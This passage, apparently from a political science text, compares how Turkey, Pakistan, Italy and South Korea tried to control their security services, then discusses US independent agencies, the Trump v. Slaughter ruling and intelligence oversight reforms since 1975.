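An armed agency can punish the elected officials who are supposed to control it, which changes the deterrence calculation described earlier. Suppose a prime minister would gain 10 by dismissing a disloyal intelligence chief, but would lose 100 if the army responded with a coup, which has a one in five chance of happening. The expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain, so the prime minister leaves the chief alone. Nobody has to make a threat, and decades may pass without a coup. A long run of elected governments is therefore weak evidence that they controlled the army.

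Security services can also watch politicians, which helps the services learn of plans to restrain them and may give them the sort of compromising material that people suspected Hoover of using. Some have income from outside the budget, such as money from foreign allies or, in Turkey and Pakistan, from large businesses run for soldiers' benefit. Some keep elected ministers out of whole areas of policy, which political scientists call reserved domains. These typically include nuclear weapons, a disputed border or a war against rebels.

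### Where the phrase "deep state" comes from

On 3 November 1996, a Mercedes hit a truck near Susurluk, a small town in northwestern Turkey. The crash killed a former deputy chief of the Istanbul police, an ultranationalist gunman named Abdullah Çatlı, and Çatlı's girlfriend. Çatlı was wanted over the murder of seven left-wing students in 1978, but he was carrying official papers signed by Mehmet Ağar, who had since become interior minister. The only survivor, Sedat Bucak, was a member of parliament whose clan ran a militia paid by the state to fight Kurdish rebels. The Cipher Brief's *The Deep State Mirage in Turkey* recalls that many Turks could explain why these people were travelling together only by a "deep state" linking security officials, politicians and gunmen.

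Turks called it the *derin devlet*, or deep state. Tikvah's *The Forgotten Story Behind the Deep State* suggests that they first used the phrase in response to the crash. According to O'Neil's *The Deep State*, a deep state has a high degree of autonomy, acts as a guardian over politics, and justifies itself by the need to defend the nation against supposed threats to its existence. Scholars still agree on little beyond that. In *The Origins and Intellectual Structure of the Deep State Literature*, Demiroz (2025) examined 64 articles published since 2009 and found the concept "elusive".

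The 1996 Susurluk car crash, and a report that an official inspector wrote for the prime minister in 1998, support the claim that some Turkish police and intelligence officials used criminals against suspected supporters of the Kurdish rebels and protected those criminals from arrest. The Cipher Brief doubts that a Turkish deep state exists, which is reasonable if the phrase means one hidden committee that runs the country, but the evidence supports this narrower claim.

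Americans use the term "deep state" much more loosely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh were among those who blamed the deep state for leaks from the White House in early 2017. A leak, even an illegal one, does not show that the leaker belongs to a network. Someone who alleges a deep state should be able to name some members, say what orders or money connected them, and identify a decision by elected officials that they defeated. By that standard, the CIA officers and gangsters who plotted against Castro come closer to the Turkish meaning than a department where many employees dislike the president.

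### Turkey's flawed trials

The Turkish army had overthrown governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and it forced another out in 1997, a few months after the Susurluk crash. Between coups, the generals told ministers what the army wanted through the National Security Council, where both had seats. The Susurluk prosecutions hardly affected this arrangement. A court convicted 14 people in 2001, including a former intelligence officer and a former head of the police special forces. Parliamentary immunity protected Ağar for years. A court convicted him in 2011, and he spent about a year in prison.

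External pressure achieved more. Turkey became a candidate for European Union membership in 1999, and the EU expected civilians to control the army. Between 2001 and 2004, Turkey gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council, limited it to giving advice, and put a civilian in charge of its staff. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's governing party also had its own reasons to want a weaker army, so it is hard to say how much the EU achieved alone.

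In 2007 police found grenades in an Istanbul house, and prosecutors began to allege that a secret organisation called Ergenekon was planning to overthrow the government. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Tracing the Deep State* describes the supposedly powerful conspirators as mostly former soldiers, some retired because of disability, along with an 84-year-old newspaper owner. But they also included Veli Küçük, a retired general with links to Susurluk and to a secretive intelligence unit of the gendarmerie, the rural police. The case thus included people who deserved investigation as well as some who seem only to have opposed the government.

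In a second case, called Sledgehammer, prosecutors accused hundreds of officers of planning a coup in 2003. A court convicted more than 300 of them in 2012. Yet some of the computer files supposedly written in 2003 used fonts that Microsoft released with Office 2007. The Constitutional Court found in 2014 that the trial had been unfair, and a retrial ended in acquittals the next year. In 2019 another court acquitted the Ergenekon defendants of belonging to the organisation, because nobody had proved that it existed.

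Many of the police officers and prosecutors behind these cases were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher who lived in the United States and was then allied with Erdoğan. Jailing the military officers opened up senior posts, and Gülen's followers took some of them. The alliance broke down in 2013, when prosecutors pursued corruption charges against people close to Erdoğan. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup in which more than 250 people died. Erdoğan blamed Gülen, who denied ordering it. Some of the officers who took part had been promoted because the trials removed their superiors.

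The trials broke the old generals' power, but much of it went to an unelected religious network. In the next purge, Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, mostly by emergency decree and without trial. In 2017 it put the national intelligence agency directly under the president. Unlike in the 1990s, an elected politician now commands the security services. But parliament did not gain the power the generals lost, and few people outside the president's office can find out what the services are doing or object to it.

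### Pakistan's army and its intelligence service

Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main spy agency, formally answers to the prime minister, but its head is nearly always a serving general whose career depends on the army chief. In the 1980s the ISI handed out American and Saudi money and weapons to Afghans fighting the Soviet army, which gave it income and foreign allies outside the control of Pakistan's parliament. The army itself has ruled the country for more than thirty years in total.

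The best-documented case of the ISI's interference is the 1990 election, which a right-wing alliance won. *Asghar Khan Case Judgment* (2020) reproduces a later affidavit by Asad Durrani, who ran the agency at the time of the election. In the affidavit, he said that the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, told him to give "logistic support" to the distribution of businessmen's donations to the alliance. He was told that the government approved, and he then opened cover accounts in three cities. According to Dawn, the petitioner in the case accused the ISI of giving politicians 140 million rupees to stop Benazir Bhutto's party from coming to power.

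Asghar Khan, a retired air marshal, brought the petition in 1996, and the Supreme Court took 16 years to rule that Beg, Durrani and the president of the time had violated the constitution. Shams (2012), in *The ISI in politics*, reports that the court ordered the government to take legal action against the two generals. The court's order, printed in The Express Tribune's *Asghar Khan case*, also abolished any "Election Cell/Political Cell" in the presidency or the intelligence agencies. But the court had no police of its own, and in 2018 the federal investigators told it that they lacked the evidence to continue.

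(Bhutto's father, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, is usually said to have set up the ISI's political cell in 1975. The army overthrew him two years later, and the military government hanged him.)

Pakistan's civilian governments have done no better at controlling the ISI. In July 2008 a new government announced that it was placing the agency under the interior ministry, then withdrew the order within a day. A 2009 American aid law called for reports on how much control civilians had over Pakistan's army. The army objected publicly, and the United States was reluctant to press the issue because it was moving supplies through Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan.

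Since then the army has gained legal protection. In November 2025 parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution, four days after the cabinet approved it. The amendment also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces, which placed him above the heads of the navy and air force. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), removing him takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, while a simple majority can remove the prime minister. He also has lifetime immunity from prosecution, and his term runs until 2030, past the next general election.

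A second law followed on 20 August 2026. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the defence chief operational command of all three services and lets him retire or discharge nearly anyone in them. The act overrides any conflicting law, but it makes him "responsible" to the federal government. The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) reports that when opposition members complained that they had no copies of the bill, the law minister told them to "learn to make use of technology" and read it on their tablets. One opposition leader asked for two or three days to study it. The opposition walked out, and the bill went from the cabinet to the president's signature in one day.

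It is hard to regard the Pakistani parliament's vote for these changes as a free decision when the legislators fear the person they are protecting, even though the vote makes the arrangement look a little like the deliberate independence of an American commission. Chatham House also mentions speculation that the politicians got something in return. The amendment gave the president lifetime immunity too, and the army may have promised to keep a shaky government in office.

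In *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, Andreopoulos contrasts Munir with the generals who seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. They pushed civilian institutions aside, whereas he has taken a privileged place within them. Andreopoulos thinks this arrangement is already proving more durable, but a year is too short to tell. It has certainly done Pakistan less harm abroad. The Citizen's *From military rule to military power* notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' political liberties, still called Pakistan "Partly Free" in 2026, despite the military's "enormous influence" over elections and policy.

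Pakistan's army can discipline the ISI, the country's main intelligence agency, in ways that elected politicians never have. In December 2025 a military court sentenced Faiz Hameed, a former head of the agency, to 14 years in prison on charges that included political activity.

### Gladio and the P2 lodge in Italy

*Turkey's Ergenekon Imbroglio and Academia's Apathy* compares Ergenekon with Gladio, a secret network in Italy, as examples of hidden power behind a parliamentary front. Turkish courts found no proof that Ergenekon existed, but Italy's prime minister confirmed to parliament that Gladio existed.

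In the 1960s Italian military intelligence kept about 157,000 files, many of them on politicians, priests and trade unionists who had nothing to do with defence. General Giovanni De Lorenzo, who had built the collection, moved on to command the Carabinieri, a military police force. During a government crisis in 1964 he prepared a plan to occupy key buildings and arrest people on an intelligence list. He never carried it out, and historians still disagree about whether he meant it as a coup, a precaution or a way to frighten the Socialists into accepting weaker reforms.

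Gladio began with a 1956 agreement between Italian military intelligence and the CIA. Its 622 officially listed members had hidden stores of weapons and were to fight behind the lines if the Soviet Union occupied Italy. In 1990, Felice Casson, a magistrate investigating a 1972 car bombing that killed three Carabinieri, found traces of the network in the intelligence archives. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti then acknowledged it, and the government dissolved it that November.

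Nobody has proved the frequent accusation that Gladio carried out the right-wing bombings that killed scores of Italians from 1969 onwards, but intelligence officers did obstruct some of the investigations. After a bomb killed 85 people at Bologna railway station in 1980, two senior military intelligence officers had explosives planted on a train to mislead the police, for which courts convicted them. A government approved Gladio at the start. The failure of control was that parliament never knew about it, and that some later prime ministers said nobody had told them.

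P2 was a secret Italian Masonic lodge run by the businessman Licio Gelli. In March 1981, magistrates investigating a banker searched Gelli's office and found a list of 962 names, including cabinet ministers, dozens of members of parliament, and the heads of both intelligence services and of the office that coordinated them. Some of those named denied joining, and a court later acquitted the lodge's leading members of conspiring against the state. But the government fell within days of publishing the list, and in 1982 parliament dissolved the lodge and banned secret societies that interfere with public bodies.

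Gelli's list also exposed the weakness of an earlier reform. In 1977 parliament had separated military from domestic intelligence, made the prime minister responsible for both, and created a committee to oversee them. The men who soon took over the new services were later found on the list. The reform had established a clear chain of command, but ministers did not know whom else their subordinates might be obeying.

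A 2007 law reorganised Italy's intelligence services again and gave the opposition the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees them. Prosecuting intelligence officers has become a less reliable check since elected governments began to oppose such cases. After CIA officers kidnapped an Egyptian cleric in Milan in 2003, a court sentenced the head of Italian military intelligence to ten years in prison for his part. The conviction was overturned in 2014 because successive governments had declared the evidence a state secret. The main charge against Oliver North was dropped for a similar reason, after the Reagan administration refused to release classified evidence.

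### South Korea's agencies, from 1979 to 2026

On 26 October 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a dinner in one of the agency's buildings. Park had set up the KCIA after taking power in a coup in 1961. It could gather intelligence and arrest people, and it used both powers against his opponents. In 1973 its agents went to a Tokyo hotel and kidnapped Kim Dae-jung, an opposition politician who later became president.

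General Chun Doo-hwan, the head of military counterintelligence, took charge of the murder investigation, which gave him authority over the KCIA, the police and the prosecutors. On 12 December he used that authority to arrest the army's chief of staff without the new president's permission, and his allies took over the army. By the following September Chun was president. As in Turkey, an investigation of one security service had helped another faction take power, although in Korea the crime was real.

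South Koreans won free presidential elections in 1987. President Kim Young-sam dismissed Chun's faction from the army in 1993, and courts convicted Chun of mutiny and treason in 1996, although he soon received a pardon. Even so, agents of the National Intelligence Service, the KCIA's successor, posted online comments to help the conservative candidate in the 2012 election, and its former director went to prison. Courts also convicted three later directors of passing the agency's secret funds to that candidate, who had won the presidency.

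In December 2020 the National Assembly responded by taking away the agency's power to investigate people suspected of helping North Korea. The police took over these cases in 2024. Conservative politicians talked of giving the power back, but they did not have the votes.

Governments dealt with military counterintelligence mostly by decree. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in dissolved Chun's old command, after investigators found that it had drafted plans for martial law and spied on the families of children who had drowned in a ferry disaster. He created a smaller replacement. Four years later President Yoon Suk Yeol renamed it the Defense Counterintelligence Command and enlarged its role.

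Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that, on his orders, the command sent people to the National Election Commission to look into rumours of fraud and supported plans to detain politicians. The command had allegedly also helped prepare a joint investigation headquarters like the one Chun used in 1979. But 190 members of the National Assembly got past soldiers and police and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection.

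The command was under the elected president's control when it helped him attack the elected legislature, so giving the president a firmer hold on it would have made matters worse. Under a plan announced in June 2026, the defence ministry instead divided the command's powers, and three separate bodies now handle counterintelligence, military security and criminal investigation. The ministry also abolished the monitoring of military personnel and promised an outside inspector general, a committee of civilian experts and regular reports to the National Assembly. The new headquarters opened in August, and Bahk notes in *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* that it rests on a presidential decree. Moon's 2018 reform also rested on a presidential decree, and it lasted four years.

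### Which reforms lasted, and where

| | Source of power | Episode that revealed it | Attempts at control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Past coups, a seat beside ministers, and the Kurdish war | Susurluk crash, 1996 | Laws backed by the EU, then flawed trials and purges | The services obey a president whom few others can check |
| Pakistan | Past coups, foreign money, and control of security policy | Affidavit about the 1990 election | A court ruling with little effect, and a ministerial order withdrawn within a day | The law protects the army chief better than the prime minister |
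| Italy | Secret files, Cold War alliances, and friends in P2 | P2 list, 1981, and Gladio, 1990 | Magistrates' inquiries and new laws | The services answer to the prime minister, and the opposition chairs the oversight committee |
| South Korea | Intelligence combined with powers of arrest | Park's murder, 1979, and martial law, 2024 | Prosecutions, a law removing powers, and several reorganisations | Three bodies share the old military command's work |

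Foreign pressure worked only while those applying it wanted reform more than the army's help. Prosecutions worked well in Italy and South Korea, where the courts had some independence from both the services and the politicians, but very badly in Turkey, where a faction controlled the police who supplied the evidence. South Korea's law on the National Intelligence Service may be the most durable single measure, because undoing it takes a majority in the assembly, but it has been in force for less than three years.

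These cases are weak evidence of how likely such domination is in an established democracy. This section includes them because the services were powerful, so they cannot show how often services become powerful. Turkey and Pakistan had repeated coups, and South Korea was a dictatorship until 1987. American officials have hidden operations from presidents and lied to Congress, but no American general has overthrown the government, so a president who dismisses an intelligence chief does not face the gamble described at the start.

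Italy is the closest comparison, since it was a democracy throughout and a founding member of NATO. Its history suggests that regular elections and a sensible law on intelligence are not enough when ministers cannot find out whom their officials are loyal to. Turkey is a warning to any government that wants to purge a supposed deep state, because a new group can take over the old one's powers if neither the legislature nor the courts can examine how replacements are chosen. South Korea's assembly stopped Yoon partly because its members could still reach their chamber and enough soldiers were reluctant to drag them out.

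## Agencies made independent on purpose

Pakistan's parliament made the army chief hard to remove when its members had good reason to fear him. Legislatures also openly use ordinary laws to make it hard to remove officials nobody fears, such as central bankers and trade commissioners. American judges have argued for a century about whether legislatures give up elected control by passing such laws or exercise it.

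### Why legislators give up control

The clearest argument for independence concerns inflation. When prices rise unexpectedly, workers become cheaper for a while and firms hire more of them, which a government facing an election may want. Suppose the government values each percentage point of unexpected inflation at 8 units and counts the harm from inflation as the square of the rate. If people believe its promise of zero inflation, its best choice is to break the promise and create 4 percent inflation, which brings 32 units of benefit from extra jobs and 16 units of harm. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent and demand wages to match. The government then delivers 4 percent, because a lower rate would reduce employment, and ends up with 16 units of harm and no extra jobs.

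A central banker who valued surprise inflation at only 2 would choose 1 percent, and the harm would fall to 1. So the government does better, by its own standards, if it gives the decision to such a person and cannot take it back. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977, and Kenneth Rogoff proposed the cautious central banker in 1985. The banker also needs protection from dismissal, because one whom the government could fire before an election would be under pressure to do what it wanted.

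Legislators also want officials to apply the law equally to everyone. A president who can dismiss the person deciding whether a company broke the law can protect friends and punish critics. Another reason to make agencies independent is to develop expertise. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in 2007 that officials will spend years mastering a subject only if they expect to keep their jobs and have some say over policy. But the officials most willing to make that effort are the ones who care most about the policy, so the experts the legislature gets are also biased.

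Terry Moe, who disputed the theory of congressional dominance, offered a less high-minded explanation in 1989. A party in power knows that its opponents will eventually return, so it may shield an agency from all politicians, including itself, to keep those opponents from taking it over. Opponents whose support it needs to create the agency will demand features that make the agency work badly. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with competitive examinations, fits Moe's account. Congress passed it after a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President Garfield, but also just after Republicans had lost the House and before the new Democratic majority took its seats.

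In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), David Lewis studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency from the president's control when the two disagreed. We would expect this if legislators were protecting policies from a particular opponent. The president's party should matter much less if they only wanted expertise.

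### The devices and their weak points

| Device | American example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Seven Federal Reserve governors serve 14 years each, with one term ending every two years | Governors who leave early give the president extra appointments |
| Dismissal only for cause | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members, until June 2026 | Courts must be willing to enforce it |
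| Multi-member board | No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party | The president picks the chair |
| Separate funding | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws on the Federal Reserve | The bureau's head can decline to ask for money |
| Civil-service protection | Most career staff can appeal against dismissal | Presidents can sometimes reclassify their jobs |

If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two of the seven Federal Reserve seats in four years and would need nearly eight years to choose a majority. But this schedule holds only if the president cannot dismiss the other governors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the other devices lose much of their force without protection from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC. The limit of three members per party did not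 help them, because it doesn't require a president to appoint anyone from the other party.

Custom can also protect officials from dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the same Supreme Court case that Congress never wrote such protection into the law for the Securities and Exchange Commission, yet for decades people assumed that its members had it.

Presidents keep considerable influence even over agencies with the full set of devices. The FTC's priorities changed under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. The Civil Aeronautics Board was also a multi-member commission, and two presidents turned it against the airline cartel just by choosing its chairmen.

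### Do independent central banks keep inflation down?

Central banks offer the best evidence on whether insulation does what its supporters promise, because many countries have them and inflation is easy to measure. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each bank's independence on criteria such as who appointed its leaders, how long they served, and whether the bank had to finance the government's deficits. Germany and Switzerland had the highest score, 4, and average inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6 percent, while Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5 percent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to bring slower growth or higher unemployment.

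However, Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on low inflation with or without an independent central bank. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that banks and other financial firms, which dislike inflation, were responsible for both the independence and the low inflation. He also found that countries with independent central banks did not lose fewer jobs when they brought inflation down. This is a problem for the theory, because people who believe a promise of lower inflation should moderate their wage demands without a recession. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron studied a larger group of countries, accounted for factors such as openness to trade, and found that independence made little difference to inflation.

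Independence is also hard to measure. The scores mostly describe laws, and a government can ignore a law or privately pressure a central bank governor. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but frequent replacement of the governor did. The link with turnover is ambiguous, because governments may dismiss governors for letting inflation rise.

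Later work has not settled the question. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi (2021) used newer methods for separating cause from correlation and found no strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence lowers inflation.

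Thomas Drechsel (2024) collected records of American presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used President Nixon's pressure on the chairman Arthur Burns before the 1972 election to identify the effects of political pressure. He found that it raised prices strongly and persistently and did little for the economy. This is better evidence about pressure than about legal protection, because Nixon pressed Burns even though Burns had that protection.

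Central bank independence probably helps somewhat, but much less than the 1993 comparison suggested. The evidence doesn't transfer easily to other agencies, because hardly any trade or safety commission has a goal that outsiders can check every month, as a central bank does.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress first limited the president's power to dismiss members of a major regulatory commission in 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. But in *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that presidents must be able to remove those for whom they "can not continue to be responsible".

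Franklin Roosevelt therefore had reason to think he was acting legally in 1933 when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC who had refused to resign. Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who had once called the FTC "an instrument of oppression", was not the neutral expert that supporters of such commissions had in mind. He died soon after his dismissal, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

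In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the commission's duties were mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so Congress could make its members independent of the president. Within weeks, the House added similar protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and many other agencies followed.

The Court extended this reasoning in 1958 and 1988, then began to retreat in 2010. In 2020 and 2021, according to Ballotpedia, it struck down protection from removal for the heads of agencies led by one person. Those decisions did not affect multi-member commissions, but the commissions' protection came into question when Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats dismissed in 2025, sued. The only reason she was given for her dismissal was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities,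 according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's first sentence on the presidency, which gives "the executive Power" to one person. To support the accountability argument described earlier, he cited James Madison's 1789 image of a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers to the president and from the president to the community.

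He then argued that the FTC clearly executes the law. It writes binding rules under vague instructions, such as a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, decides cases in-house, and sues companies for large sums. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts also saw no clear limit to the opposing argument. If Congress could protect these commissioners, he thought, it could also protect the leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

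Sotomayor replied that the Constitution mentions only one way to remove officers, impeachment by Congress. It also makes the president share the power of appointment with the Senate and lets Congress decide which offices exist. Parliament had often limited the English king's power to dismiss officials, so she doubted that the founders silently gave presidents more power than that. More than a dozen presidents had also accepted protected commissions without vetoing any.

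Her main argument, like Gorsuch's warning, started from the broad powers Congress had given protected commissions. She said that removing the protection while leaving the powers produces "an Executive Branch that Congress never dreamed of establishing". Roberts answered that Congress cannot gain a right to the president's power by relying on a mistaken precedent.

Roberts has much the simpler rule for who should answer for a decision. But Sotomayor was right that elected politicians had made the arrangement he struck down. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, voters could elect a Congress to end commissioners' protection from removal, but restoring that protection now would take a constitutional amendment or a different Court.

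### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* five to four. In August 2025 the president had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the government did not challenge governors' protection from removal without cause, but argued that the president alone could decide what counted as cause. Roberts thought this would turn the protection into "at-will employment" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026).

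The Court held that judges may review such a dismissal, that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond before being dismissed, and that the protection is constitutional. It let Cook stay while her case continued, but did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify dismissing her.

Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC by relying on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely outside presidents' control. It is doubtful that this history justifies the distinction. Private shareholders chose most of the First Bank's directors. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which is much like the FTC's work. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional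 Research Service. Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve if he had to decide the point.

The exception for the Federal Reserve makes more sense as a practical judgment. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that doubts about the bank's independence could destabilise the economy. But Sotomayor asked why such reasoning should protect monetary policy and not nuclear safety.

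### Career officials

The majority in *Slaughter* did not say whether Congress may still protect officials below an agency's head from removal. An 1886 precedent supports protection for some of them, but Madison's chain of dependence includes the "lowest officers", so the majority's reasoning could also apply to officials far below the head.

The administration had already begun to weaken those protections by regulation. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F, a category for career staff who influence policy, and President Biden abolished it within days of taking office. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (2026) revived the idea as Schedule Policy/Career. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026) reports an estimate of 50,000 affected people, about 2 percent of the federal workforce. By comparison, presidents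 currently fill about 4,000 posts.

People in the new category stay in career jobs but cannot appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or contest their reclassification. They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation, according to FedManager. The rule took effect on 9 March (COSSA, *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns*, 2026), but no one moves into the category until the president signs an order listing the positions (E&E News, *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who ‘thwart’ him*). Unions and an environmental employees' group filed an updated lawsuit on 4 March (Economic Policy Institute, *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*, 2026).

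The government's stated reason in the rule was that "policy resistance is a significant problem" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*). Such resistance does happen. For example, a CIA chemist kept a poison that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Critics such as the legal group Democracy Forward say the rule sidesteps protections Congress guaranteed and makes political firings possible (quoted in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026).

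Removing job protection makes officials obey whoever can dismiss them, and that person may not be a politician. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI agents had no civil-service protection, which helped him hide the bureau's work from attorneys general.

In 2007 David Lewis found that federal programmes run by career managers received better management grades from George W. Bush's budget office than those run by political appointees. Presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, so the appointees may not be the only cause of the lower grades. Lewis also compared programmes by who ran them, whereas the new rule changes how easily career officials can lose their jobs.

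### Is insulation an escape from voters?

Courts could overturn the FTC's decisions, and Congress cut back its powers around 1980. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, therefore goes too far in complaining that FTC commissioners could make policy, prosecute and judge "with no meaningful check on their power". But voters can have little control over an agency even when it is subject to such checks. Suppose they elect a president and a majority in both houses who want a new policy, and commissioners appointed years earlier refuse to adopt it. Congress could overrule the commissioners with a new statute, but a minority in the Senate can often block one, leaving the old policy in place.

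Defenders of insulation answer that commissioners who refuse are often carrying out a statute that Congress has not repealed. This is convincing when the statute is specific. If Congress has forbidden a certain kind of merger, a commissioner who blocks one against the president's wishes is obeying elected officials. But when the statute forbids only "unfair" conduct, the commissioner decides what is unfair mostly by their own opinion, and it is much less plausible to call that decision the will of Congress.

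So the case for insulating an agency from elected control is strongest where legislators set a goal that outsiders can check, or where officials apply settled rules to particular people. It is weak where the agency mostly makes policy.

*Slaughter* should eventually produce better evidence, because many commissions will lose their protection at about the same time while their statutes stay the same. Researchers could compare how commissions treat similar companies before and after the ruling. More investigations of companies that had criticised the president, or fewer of companies that had supported him, would favour the dissent. It would strengthen the majority's case if companies' political ties made no difference and commissions dropped policies that voters had turned against.

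Insulation may also have protected less than its defenders hoped. In September 2025, nine months before the ruling, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night host's remarks and warned broadcasters of "additional work" for the commission if they did not act. Gorsuch cited the episode as an example of the powers these agencies already used, and worried about what a president could do by coordinating all of them.

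## Intelligence oversight since 1975 and how well it has held

By the early 1970s, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had a degree of independence that nobody had voted to give them, unlike trade commissioners and central bankers, whom Congress had deliberately shielded from presidents. Between 1974 and 1991, Congress and the Justice Department tried to bring the three agencies back under control. Most of the reforms require someone inside an agency to inform an outsider or get an outsider's permission.

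### The gap each reform closed

The Church Committee could not establish whether a president had ordered Castro's assassination, partly because officials had treated nods and hints as approval. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which Congress passed in December 1974, made it hard for a president to deny knowing about a covert operation. It barred the CIA from spending money on one abroad unless the president had found it important to national security, and it required a report to Congress. But a finding could still be oral, or could come after the event, as one did in the Iran-Contra affair. In 1991 Congress required written findings, banned retroactive ones and applied the rule to every agency.

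At the FBI, Hoover had decided for himself who was subversive. Attorney General Edward Levi's guidelines, which took effect on 5 April 1976, confined domestic security investigations to people whose actions, not just their words, suggested they would use force in breaking federal law. The guidelines also separated short preliminary inquiries from full investigations and made field offices report both. The ten-year limit on directors' terms, set the same year, was meant to prevent another Hoover.

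Before 1976, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees, such as Senator Stennis, supervised the CIA alongside their other work. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House set one up in 1977, each with its own staff. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about illegal activities. But in extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders.

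The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) addressed wiretaps that an attorney general had approved once and then forgotten. It created a secret court of ordinary federal judges chosen by the chief justice. For an order from this court, the government must generally show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or the agent of one, and is using the place or telephone it wants to monitor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). An order against an American usually expires after 90 days, so the FBI could no longer tap someone for years on one signature, as it had with Martin Luther King.

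The last gap was that the CIA's internal investigator was not independent. In 1967 the agency's inspector general wrote a detailed account of the Castro plots for Richard Helms, who had been involved in them, and Congress did not see it until 1975. Congress created independent inspectors general for a dozen departments and agencies in 1978 and gave the CIA one in 1989. The president appoints the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent. The CIA's director can stop an inquiry to protect national security but must explain why to the intelligence committees.

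### What the auditors found at the FBI

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the FBI's domestic intelligence work from just before the guidelines took effect and again from just after. For the first review, *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), GAO sampled 898 of the 19,659 cases that ten field offices had acted on in 1974. It estimated that agents had opened about 36 percent of the cases on individuals with only "soft" evidence. In 86 percent of those, the bureau never found a link to a suspect group. About 1.3 percent of all cases on individuals led to a conviction.

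Keller (1977), in *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations*, reported how much had changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pending domestic intelligence matters | 9,814 (June 1975) | 642 (June 1977) |
| Organisations under investigation | 157 (during 1974) | 17 (October 1977, full investigations only) |
| Agents on this work | 788 (March 1975) | 143 (July 1977) |
| Informants | About 1,100 (November 1975) | About 100 (October 1977) |

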